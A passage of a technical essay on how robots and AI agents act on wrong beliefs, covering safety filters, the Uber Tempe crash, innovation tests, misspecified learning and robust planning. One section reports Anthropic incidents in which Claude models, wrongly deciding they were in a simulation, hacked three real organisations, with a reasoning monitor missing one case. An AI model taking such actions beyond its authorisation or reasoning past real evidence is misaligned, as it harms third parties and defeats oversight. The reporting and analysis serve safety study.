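| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s steps | 21% | 66% | 1% | 0% |
| Steering by the average only | 0% | 51% | 63% | 53% |
| Steering and safety filter | 0% | 51% | 2% | 5% |
| Steering and information gathering | 97% | 100% | 59% | 97% |
| All three parts | 0% | 99% | 2% | 95% |

The tree-search planners' high violation rates don't measure a gap between predicted and actual violations, because the planners limited an expected cost based on distance to the unsafe region and had no set limit on the probability of entering it. With planning steps of one second, the search looked further ahead and the robot reached the goal more often, but it entered the unsafe region two or three times as often as with short steps. Vahs and colleagues explain that shorter steps allow more frequent corrections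 to the belief.

The Antenna task shows that a low violation rate can mean little on its own. Both tree-search planners were almost perfectly safe there because they never reached the goal. The safety filter without information gathering was nearly as safe, but it rarely reached the goal because the robot got stuck in places where its belief was too uncertain for it to move on safely.

The safety filter does guarantee a probability of safety that can be compared with the results. For these two tasks, Vahs and colleagues required a 99% chance of safety between one measurement and the next. Over a run of 50 measurements, this guarantees only a 61% chance of staying safe, but the robot stayed safe in 98% to 100% of runs. If 100 runs produce no violations, however, we can conclude only that the true risk is probably below 3%, and if they produce two, it could be as high as about 6%.

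The simulation also appears to have matched the planner's model. For each task, the paper gives one set of equations for the robot's motion and one for its sensor, and it describes no difference between the simulated robot and the filter's model. The results are therefore evidence that the filter's approximations, including its finite set of particles, did little harm. They don't show what would happen if the sensor missed more than the model assumes. The hardware trials were demonstrations of individual runs, so they don't provide a violation rate either.

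### The crash in Tempe

Accidents can show what happens when the test world and the model differ. The cases below illustrate how a system can act on a wrong picture of its surroundings, but the systems had no formal limit on a cost computed from a belief, so there is no planned cost to compare with the outcome.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle from Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph and its sensors detected her in good time, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

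At that speed, the car covers about 113 m in 5.6 seconds. A steady deceleration of 1.8 m/s², which is gentle for a car, would have stopped it in that distance. But the system had no reason to brake as long as it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

The system changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). *Blind Spot*, a short account of the investigation, adds that the system restarted its tracking each time. A newly tracked object has no past positions from which to calculate a speed or direction, so the car kept discarding the evidence that she was moving. About 1.5 seconds before the impact, when she was already partly in its lane, it planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still.

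In the terms of the earlier proof, the system's belief was no longer based on the full history. The robot at the kerb that remembers only its last two readings has a similar fault. More sensor data would not have fixed either fault, because both systems threw away data they already had.

When the car finally detected that a collision was coming, its design did not allow emergency braking to reduce the severity of the crash and relied on the human operator to act. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the 39 mph impact.

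The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the software's failure to predict the path of a pedestrian crossing away from a junction. The software's mistaken belief was therefore only one of several factors in the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and the NTSB treated a test vehicle's errors as something its developer should expect and guard against.

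Uber later told the investigators that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This is the company's assessment of its own fix. It is plausible, since a car at 45 mph travels about 80 m in four seconds, but it covers only one scene, which the developers already knew about.

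### AI models that took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the AI company gave its Claude language models hacking exercises against fictional targets. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the internet available, and in six test runs the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

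Chattopadhayay and Halder pointed out that language-model agents keep a log of text, not a probability distribution over states. The only direct evidence of their beliefs is the reasoning they write. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct. When outside systems responded to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

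The model's observation model may have been out of date. If its training data came mostly from earlier years, a clock showing 2026 would seem unlikely on the real internet, even though the real internet would show exactly that. Seeing the clock would then wrongly lower the model's belief that it was on the real internet.

Suppose an agent trusts its instructions and gives only a 1% chance that it is on the real internet. It then sees four independent signs, each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 86%, but an agent that treats every sign as equally likely in both cases stays at 1%. If an action does harm only on the real internet, the first agent's computed safety cost for that action is 86 times the second's, although both saw the same evidence.

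In July, Anthropic said that the models had acted on a false belief and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. Anthropic revised this account in September 2026, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in more detail. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and it regrets making strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

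The evidence for this revision is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points within the original run and edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results from the run without the earlier context were also much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. If an agent acts the same way when its belief changes, the stated belief may be more of a justification than a cause, and correcting it would not be enough to make the agent safe.

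The other two models fit the pattern of a wrong belief in different ways:

- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was on a full replica. It stopped its attack as soon as it realised its mistake. This is the clearest case of an agent acting on a wrong picture, although when Anthropic reran parts of the record, the model continued its attack in most of the reruns.
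- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Its belief about the world was right and its belief about its permission was wrong. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

The six cases among the 141,006 runs in the July review don't give the rate at which a wrong belief leads to a violation, because a run could go wrong in this way only if its instructions were false. Both accounts also come from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the records for METR's own investigation.

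An agent's wrong belief can also undermine the safeguards around it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion, that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. Monitors that block actions while the model is running reliably caught the same behaviour.

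Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic tested the newer models on a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

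## Can an agent notice the gap from its own observations?

The tests described so far used a roadside camera, a simulator or an accident investigation to find out what really happened. A robot in service usually has only its own readings. These can reveal that its model is wrong, but not always, because two models can predict exactly the same readings but different levels of danger.

### Two sensors with the same record

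Suppose the robot at the kerb takes one reading per episode, on a road where a vehicle is coming 10% of the time. A good sensor misses 20% of vehicles and returns "clear" on 90% of empty roads. A poor sensor misses 65% of vehicles and returns "clear" on 85% of empty roads. Their overall rates of "clear" are

good sensor: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83

poor sensor: 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.83

After a "clear" reading, the risk of meeting a vehicle is 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4% with the good sensor and 0.065 / 0.83 = 7.8% with the poor one. The robot can't learn which sensor it has by collecting more single readings, because both sensors read "clear" 83% of the time.

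Better analysis of the readings cannot solve this problem. The readings have the same distribution with both sensors, so any rule that uses them to approve or refuse a crossing approves with the same probability p in both cases. If the crossing is acceptable with the good sensor and unacceptable with the poor one, the rule wrongly approves with probability p when the sensor is poor and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p when it is good. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that these two error rates always add up to at least 1, however much data the rule collects, and that the bound loosens only in proportion to how distinguishable the cases are. Such a system can still be safe if its designer has ruled out the poor sensor beforehand, or if the agent chooses an action that is safe with either sensor.

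Ambiguous readings are a separate problem from an ambiguous model. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) constructs physical scenes whose images match pixel for pixel, although a hidden orientation makes opposite actions best. An agent that knew the dynamics exactly and used the images optimally still did worse than one that knew the orientation. But the agent without that knowledge can still give each orientation its correct probability, so its computed cost is right. The robot at the kerb has a gap because its filter assumes that one of the two sensor models is correct.

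### What breaks the tie

True outcomes quickly show whether the sensor is good or poor. In 200 episodes with a "clear" reading, a camera would find about 5 vehicles if the sensor is good and about 16 if it is poor.

Second readings can also show which sensor the robot has. Under its usual policy, the robot looks again after a "clear", and the second reading is also "clear" 88.3% of the time with the good sensor and 83.4% with the poor one. Over 1,000 episodes, the difference is about 40 readings, more than four standard deviations. This works only if the robot knows how often vehicles come and the readings are independent given the state.

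If the robot doesn't know how often vehicles come, two readings per episode are not enough for it to notice the gap between its computed risk and its actual risk. If a vehicle were coming 20% of the time, and the sensor missed 41% of vehicles and returned "clear" on 93.5% of empty roads, the robot would get "clear" twice in 73.3% of episodes and "clear, blocked" in 9.7%, the same rates its model predicts. Its actual risk per crossing would be 4.6%, about eight times the 0.55% it computes.

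The readings supply only two independent frequencies, but the robot has three unknowns to estimate (the vehicle rate and the sensor's two error rates). A third reading would supply another frequency. It would be "clear" 89.6% of the time if the robot's model is right and 91.1% of the time on the other road. Telling those apart reliably takes roughly 3,500 episodes that reach a third reading. With a camera, 100 crossings would provide much of the evidence needed, because they would include four or five vehicles instead of fewer than one.

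Epidemiologists face the same arithmetic when they have no perfect test for a disease. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, consider one population that takes three different tests. There are seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates per test. The eight patterns of results give seven independent counts, which is just enough. Two tests in two populations with different prevalences also work, with six unknowns and six counts, but the method can perform very badly if the prevalences are similar.

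*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) builds on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal that covers more hidden states. For a vehicle and an empty road, three independent readings are enough if each responds differently to the two states. Even then, the data don't show which state is which. The robot's model would produce the same record as a road with vehicles 90% of the time and a sensor that returns "clear" for 90% of vehicles and 20% of empty roads. The designer therefore has to know that "clear" is evidence of an empty road.

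All of this depends on the readings being independent. Lewis and Torgerson warn that two tests may share a biological basis and so make the same mistakes, and each correlation the analyst allows for adds an unknown. If the robot's second reading always repeated the first, the robot would notice that it never gets "clear, blocked". But a perfect sensor on a road where vehicles are present 17% of the time would produce the same record. The risk after a "clear" reading is 2.4% with the repeating sensor and zero with the perfect one, so the robot would know its model was wrong but not whether it was in danger.

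Engineers have tried to estimate the error rates of car sensors in this way. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) used five sensors with overlapping fields of view and got rates of the same order of magnitude as those from labelled data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) came close to the labelled rates on driving data from Waymo, but its estimates were not robust to changes in the method's settings. That precision may be enough to find a broken sensor, but it is not enough for the robot at the kerb, which reaches its limit if the miss rate is 27% instead of 20%.

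The robot could also stay within its 1% risk limit without knowing which road it is on. If it waited for four "clear" readings, its risk per crossing would be about 0.03% on the road it assumes and 0.92% on the road with twice as many vehicles. But on the road it assumes, it would then cross in 59% of episodes instead of 73%.

### The innovation test

A filter predicts each new reading before it arrives, so an agent can check whether its prediction errors have the size that its model implies. Engineers call the difference between a reading and its prediction the innovation. For a single number, the test statistic is

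NIS = (reading − predicted reading)² / predicted variance

Normalised innovation squared (NIS) is the squared difference between a sensor reading and its predicted value, divided by the variance the filter expects for that difference. If a robot's belief about its position has a standard deviation of 3 m and its sensor noise has one of 4 m, the difference should have a standard deviation of 5 m, so a reading 10 m from its prediction has a NIS of 4. With several measurements at once, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and the average NIS equals the number of measurements if the filter is right. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts NIS with NEES, which tests the estimate itself but needs the true state.

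For the robot at the kerb, the equivalent check compares the frequencies of its readings with the ones it predicts.

| What differs from the model | First reading "clear" | Second reading "clear" after a first | Risk per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.0% | 88.3% | 0.55% |
| Sensor returns "clear" on 70% of empty roads, not 90% | 65.0% | 68.5% | 0.90% |
| A vehicle is coming in 20% of episodes, not 10% | 76.0% | 86.3% | 1.2% |
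| On an empty road, a vehicle arrives after the last reading 1% of the time | 83.0% | 88.3% | 1.5% |
| Sensor misses 40% of vehicles, not 20% | 85.0% | 87.6% | 2.1% |
| 20% vehicles, 41% misses, "clear" on 93.5% of empty roads | 83.0% | 88.3% | 4.6% |

How much a fault surprises the agent is a poor guide to how dangerous the fault is. The robot would notice the sensor with too many false alarms within a few dozen episodes, although that fault does not push it over its limit. It would need about 3,000 first readings to notice the sensor that misses 40% of vehicles, and it would never notice the late vehicles or the fault in the last row.

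The innovation test can also miss a constant bias. Suppose a filter averages 100 readings of a stationary object, each with a noise standard deviation of 8 m, and reports a standard deviation of 0.8 m for its estimate. If the readings are also 8 m too long on average, the estimate will be about 8 m off, or ten reported standard deviations. The next reading will have the same bias, so it will differ from the filter's prediction only by noise, and the innovations will look normal.

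Something like this happened in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), which simulates a mobile-phone network that tracks a drone by its radio echoes. The average NIS was 0.55, while a correct filter would average 3, so the filter seemed too cautious. But the average NEES was 23.29 instead of 4, so the filter was badly overconfident. The distance readings were consistently off by about 8 m, with a spread of only 2.3 m. The filter assumed 8 m of noise, which was enough to hide the bias.

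An engineer who had only the NIS would have lowered the assumed noise and made the filter even more overconfident. No single noise setting could fix both statistics, since raising the assumed noise lowers both. The paper also attributes the problem to the filter's simple motion model and its assumption of a fixed altitude. The altitude can't be measured with one transmitter and a bearing, but adding a second transmitter made it measurable.

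Many trackers discard readings that are too surprising, because these are probably errors. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this lowers the average NIS even when the filter is perfect. When each reading has two components and the threshold should accept 95% of readings, the accepted readings have an average NIS of 1.68 instead of 2. The paper corrects for this by dividing by the expected shrinkage factor, which restores the average to 2.

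The threshold also hides real faults. If the innovations have twice the variance that the filter predicts, the average NIS should be 4, but the accepted readings average only 2.3, or 2.7 after Or's correction. The rejection rate is a clearer sign, because the filter discards 22% of its readings instead of 5%. Engineers who tune the noise until the accepted readings average 2 will set it too low. Or warns that this can lead the filter to reject more valid readings.

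### Learning settles on the least-wrong model

An agent that learns from its readings corrects its own model only if, as with Dawid's rain forecaster, the truth is among the models it considers. Otherwise its belief concentrates on the models closest to the truth, as Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, found, and as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for much larger families of models. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If reading o really occurs with probability q(o) and a model gives it probability m(o), the divergence is

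D = Σₒ q(o) log( q(o) / m(o) )

Suppose the robot at the kerb has the poor sensor, which has a 65% miss rate. It takes as given a vehicle rate of 10% and a "clear" rate of 90% on empty roads, and learns only the miss rate. If it uses single readings, it settles on a miss rate of 20%, because that predicts the observed 83% of "clear" readings. More data only makes it more confident in this wrong figure. If it also uses second readings, no miss rate fits both frequencies, and it settles on about 32% as the best compromise. It then computes a 1.4% risk after two "clear" readings, but the true risk is 6.1%.

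Berk also found that more than one model may tie for closest to the truth, and that the belief need not settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. Each head triples its odds on 75%, and each tail divides them by three. If it starts with even odds, then after 55 heads and 45 tails it favors 75% by 59,049 to 1. A later run of tails can make it almost as certain of 25%. Over many flips, the agent is nearly always confident in one of these two wrong values.

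The closest model can also depend on the agent's actions. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a steady state in which an agent acts optimally on its belief, and that belief is the best fit to the data its actions produce. In one example, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so the comments have no effect, but the instructor thinks the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the comment.

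If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises the rest, students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and get worse by the same amount after praise. The best-fitting explanation in the instructor's model is that criticism works. The instructor therefore starts criticising some good performances too, which changes the data but doesn't reveal the mistake.

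*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) extends the idea to agents whose actions change the state of the world. The divergence weights each state and action by how often the agent's own strategy leads there, so errors about states it rarely visits hardly count. Experiments can also have a negative expected value to the agent in these problems. The paper's steady states describe sufficiently impatient agents in general, but they describe patient agents only if those agents see nothing left to learn.

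Such an error can stay harmless until somebody changes the policy. Suppose the robot's sensor restarts after every "blocked" reading and then always returns "clear". The robot stays put after "blocked", so its record contains no readings taken after a restart, and it cannot learn about the error from that record. If the designer lets it take a third reading after "clear, blocked", the robot will compute a 4.2% risk when that reading is "clear". The third reading carries no information, so the true risk is still 16.5%. The risk per episode would be 2.0% instead of the planned 0.72%.

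*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI systems that choose between an honest and a flattering answer. With a correct model, the system settles on honesty whenever honest answers succeed more often than flattering ones. With the paper's misspecified model, honesty is guaranteed only if honest answers succeed more than half the time and flattering ones less than half. If honest answers succeed 80% of the time and flattering ones 60%, honesty is the best choice, but the system is not guaranteed to learn it.

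### A safety filter that measures its own errors

Robots that plan with a learned world model have the same difficulty, because the model that makes the predictions often also estimates how reliable those predictions are. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested whether a safety filter does better if it relies on the errors it observes.

Their filters use a learned safety value. For each latent state, this is the worst safety margin the robot would meet if it acted as safely as possible from then on, and a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The filters replace the planned action when the value of the predicted next state falls to a threshold. But the value is learned inside the world model, so it will be too high if the model predicts harmless outcomes for dangerous actions.

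The method was compared with three others. LatentSafe uses the learned value unchanged. UNISafe trains several prediction networks and treats a state as unsafe if they disagree too much. ACoFi raises its threshold when the estimated value of an action is higher than the value computed one step later, which suggests the estimate was too optimistic.

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery patch that made the car 1.5 times faster. The car crashed with every comparison filter. The prediction networks were trained on the same runs, which didn't include the patch, so they all made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside it, and it stayed below the alarm level until the collision.

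ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. Both of the values it compares came from the same wrong model, and under that model the car was getting safer. The comparison checks whether the model is consistent with itself, so it can miss errors in a model that is consistent but wrong.

Cao and Bansal's method measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the next camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, chosen so that the error should exceed it in only a fixed share of steps. If the error exceeds the radius more often than that, the filter enlarges it. The filter then searches within the radius for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered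 the patch, and the car turned away in time.

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The model trained on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of them failures. Under ordinary conditions, the new method failed least often and succeeded about as often as the others. In one case, a picture reconstructed from the worst state the method found showed the vase toppling.

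Cao and Bansal then made the model less accurate by changing the length of its time step or feeding it images that were up to four steps old. Their method completed the task most often and failed much less than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe failed least, but it often stalled because it kept treating unfamiliar states as unsafe. Their method also left more runs unfinished than it had with the more accurate model. After the filter steps in, the original controller has to resume from a position it was never trained on.

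In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures through each of the four methods, 480 runs in all.

| Condition | Recorded failures that the filters prevented |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | Every method prevented a significant number |
| The arm suddenly jerks the tomato out of the pan | The new method and UNISafe prevented many, LatentSafe and ACoFi few |
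| Camera images ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second | The new method prevented the most, and the best of the others 50% fewer |

These rates are uncertain because each condition had only 20 recorded failures. A method that prevented 10 of them could have a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. The arm also replayed fixed movements, so the test doesn't show how a controller would respond after an intervention, and UNISafe had no chance to stall as it did in simulation.

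Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the observed error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, in at least 75% of runs, the share of such steps is at most

20% + 25% + 17/T

where T is the number of steps. The 20% is the target for the adaptive radius, the 25% comes from capping the radius at a value calibrated on 30 earlier runs, and the last term allows for the time it takes to adapt. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, this permits errors outside the radius 56% of the time.

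The bound concerns prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal say that the method has no formal safety guarantee. It also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and that may stop being true as soon as the filter makes recovery movements that the calibration runs don't contain. The filter also becomes more cautious only after the model has made an error. The computation took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the others but within the 67 available.

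The signal can miss the same hazards as the innovation test. If a hazard doesn't show up in the camera image, the predicted and inferred states can agree while the danger grows. This would happen with wax overheating in front of an ordinary camera.

### Uncertainty that fades while the error grows

Disagreement between prediction networks can mislead even when it starts out high. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained world models of a widely used type on four simulated movement tasks, each with five networks to measure disagreement. The models predicted 50 steps ahead without new images. The researchers then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

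When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement between the networks was high at first but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues think that the model's predictions drift towards regions of its latent space that training covered well, whether or not the real body goes there. The networks agree in those regions, so their disagreement falls. The predictions of a comparable model that worked directly with positions and speeds became visibly unstable instead.

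The models also overestimated rewards in their long predictions, probably because the trained agent did well in the familiar regions. A planner that adds up costs over such predictions could underestimate the costs for the same reason, although Berger and colleagues measured only rewards. They describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative, and it covers one family of models. They suspect that the models' design causes the drift and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix it. When the models received new images at every step, their predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar states improved, which supports checking predictions against observations, as Cao and Bansal do.

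Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, instead train the model to report how much experience supports each prediction. Their model, LucidWM, treats the outputs of its prediction network as an amount of evidence S, and defines its doubt about a step as

doubt = 2 / (2 + S)

A standard model of this type in effect uses S = 198, which gives a doubt of 1%, for every step, including steps unlike anything in its training. LucidWM's training pushes S towards zero wherever experience doesn't support a higher value. The agent then multiplies together its trust (roughly one minus the doubt) in each step of a predicted sequence, so a doubtful early step reduces the weight of every later one.

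In one test, LucidWM signalled doubt before each of 20 consecutive falls, while the usual measure, the spread of the prediction, did so before none. With only 20 falls, the true detection rate could be as low as 86%. In a navigation task, acting on trust cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190.

This kind of doubt measures whether an action in a given scene resembles past experience, so it should help most when the robot does something new. On a slippery patch that looks like ordinary ground, the scene and the action would both be familiar, so the doubt would probably stay low until the robot had already travelled too far.

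## What narrows the gap, and what does each method assume?

An agent that can't measure its own errors can still allow for them in advance. Most methods add a margin for errors in the estimated state, plan for the worst model in a set, calibrate on past errors, or guard against a range of distributions. Each replaces the assumption that the model is correct with a weaker one that a designer has a better chance of checking, such as "the position estimate is never more than 40 cm off".

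### Adding a margin for estimation error

Control engineers often keep a robot safe with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is negative when the robot is unsafe and zero or positive otherwise. A safety filter lets a command through only if h will not fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Suppose a robot drives towards a line 2 m away and can set its speed directly. If x is the distance it has covered, then h = 2 − x. With α equal to 1 per second, the rule limits its speed to 2 − x metres per second.

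The rule requires the true x. If the robot's estimate x̂ is 40 cm too low, the robot brakes 40 cm too late and stops 40 cm past the real line, even though x̂ stays on the safe side throughout.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, corrected for this by subtracting the largest effect that an estimation error could have:

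(rate of change of h at x̂) − ε (A + B |u|) ≥ −α h(x̂)

ε is the largest possible error in the estimate, and |u| is the size of the command. A and B describe how quickly the terms of the rule can change between neighbouring states. In the example, A is 1 and B is 0, so the speed limit becomes 2 − x̂ − ε. The table shows where the robot stops if ε is 40 cm.

| Error in the position estimate | Ordinary filter stops at | Filter with the margin stops at |
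|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 40 cm too low | 2.4 m | 2.0 m |
| 40 cm too high | 1.6 m | 1.2 m |
| 60 cm too low | 2.6 m | 2.2 m |

Dean and colleagues prove that the true state never leaves the safe set if the error never exceeds ε and there is always a command that satisfies the rule. They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle (probably radians, so about 11 degrees), the true state left the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the new one. The same happened when the robot estimated its position and pitch with a model trained on 800 labelled camera images. In that run, the robot stayed safe under the new filter, but the theorem did not strictly cover it because the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2.

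Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, moved the test to a real Segway that had to stay within 2 m of its origin while its operator commanded 1 m/s. They also made the filter check that a fallback manoeuvre could still bring the robot to a safe state, so that a safe command would exist. In simulation, with a position estimate 40 cm too low, the ordinary filter let the true state leave the safe set after 3 seconds. With the same filter, the real robot, which located itself with a camera, left the safe set after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position was still inside the limit. The filter with a margin kept both the estimated and the true state safe.

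These were demonstrations of single runs, and the designers knew roughly how large the error would be. Cosner and colleagues chose 40 cm after comparing the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system, which a robot in service would not have. A darker room or a blank wall could produce a larger error. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and the robot's own estimate would not show this.

The bound is hard to obtain for learned sensors because machine-learning analysis usually deals with average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the error at every state. Dean and colleagues assume that the error at a state is at most a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images taken nearby. This suggests where to collect more images, but halving the second term takes four times as many nearby images, and the designer still has to know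 the constants.

A large ε can also leave no permitted command. In practice, engineers then let the filter break the rule at a heavy penalty, which keeps the robot running but gives up the strict guarantee.

A margin of this kind doesn't help the robot at the kerb, which has to decide whether a vehicle is there using a sensor that sometimes misses one completely. Any set of states guaranteed to include the true one must therefore include "vehicle" after every reading, so the robot would never cross.

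### Applying the margin to the whole belief

Many beliefs put no upper limit on the error, and some have several peaks. Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, therefore compute h for every sample in the belief. Their filter keeps the robot safe in at least 90% of the belief. Because the number of samples is finite, the filter uses a stricter limit on the samples themselves. With 200 samples, for example, it allows 12 unsafe ones instead of 20, which gives 95% confidence that the belief itself meets the 90% requirement.

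In a simulation, an underwater robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving object. With 1,000 samples, it collided in 2 of 100 runs. A version that used only the average of h over the belief collided in 70, because the average can be well within the safe range even when the belief gives a 10% probability to a collision course.

The method can also allow for a wrong belief. The designer chooses ℓ, the most the belief may understate the probability of being unsafe, and the filter lowers its limit on the computed risk by ℓ. When the object moved 20% faster than the robot assumed, the robot collided in 11 of 100 runs without this allowance. With a limit of 10% and an ℓ of 9 percentage points, it collided in one. The allowance makes the filter much stricter, since with 500 samples it accepts one unsafe sample instead of 38.

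The robot received no new readings during these runs, so the speed error added about 21 cm to its position error every second. A fixed ℓ will eventually be too small for this growing error. ℓ also has to be smaller than the risk limit. At the kerb, a sensor that misses 40% of vehicles makes the belief 1.6 percentage points too low after two "clear" readings, more than the 1% limit. After three, the error is 0.84 points, and the computed risk of 0.12% fits within the remaining 0.16 points.

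*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to an unknown number of objects. In this version, the total weight of the samples in a region is the expected number of objects there. If the number of objects follows a Poisson distribution, a region with an expected Λ objects is empty with probability exp(−Λ). To keep the risk below 5%, the expected number of objects in the danger zone must therefore be less than ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051.

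In one simulation, the robot had to keep four moving objects in view. Filters that reduced the belief to one best estimate per object lost sight of at least one object in 31 or 49 of 100 runs, depending on how they chose the estimate. The filter that used all the samples did so in 5 runs at a 20% risk level and in none at 1%.

This paper also addresses a problem that Vahs and colleagues had to assume away: a new reading can suddenly move the belief into the danger zone. Between readings, the controller keeps to a stricter limit than the real one. If it aims for 1% and the real limit is 5%, a reading can add up to 0.041 expected objects to the danger zone without breaking the real limit. An object that appears from behind an obstacle can add nearly 1, which a margin of this size can't cover. The paper leaves errors in the belief itself to future work.

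### Planning for the worst model in a set

A designer who doubts the sensor model can replace its uncertain probabilities with ranges. A robust POMDP has a set of possible models instead of one, and its solution is the policy with the best worst case over that set. Robust planning chooses a policy for a given range of sensor drift, whereas Kraske and colleagues computed how much drift a given policy could tolerate.

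Suppose the designer of the robot at the kerb knows only that the sensor misses between 20% and 40% of vehicles. After two "clear" readings, the worst-case risk across this range is 2.1%, so the robot must not cross. After three, it is 0.97%, so the robot may cross. The robot therefore waits for a third reading even if its sensor misses only 20% of vehicles, in which case the actual risk after that reading is 0.12%, an eighth of the risk it computes.

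Widening the range makes the robot more cautious. In the table, the range always starts at 20%, and the last column assumes the true miss rate is 20%.

| Highest miss rate in the set | "Clear" readings needed | Worst-case risk per crossing | Crossings in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.55% | 7,330 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.97% | 6,569 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.58% | 5,315 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.97% | 4,783 |
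| 90% | never crosses | 10% | 0 |

In the last row, the sensor might return "clear" as often when a vehicle is present as when the road is empty. A "clear" reading might then be no evidence that the road is empty, so the worst-case risk never falls below the initial 10%.

The same idea works for a monitor that watches a system and raises an alarm. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a plane that has to abandon its landing if vehicles on the ground might get too close. The model is an interval hidden Markov model, which gives a range for each transition probability. Like a POMDP, it has hidden states and noisy readings, but it has no actions. After each sequence of readings, the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within those ranges.

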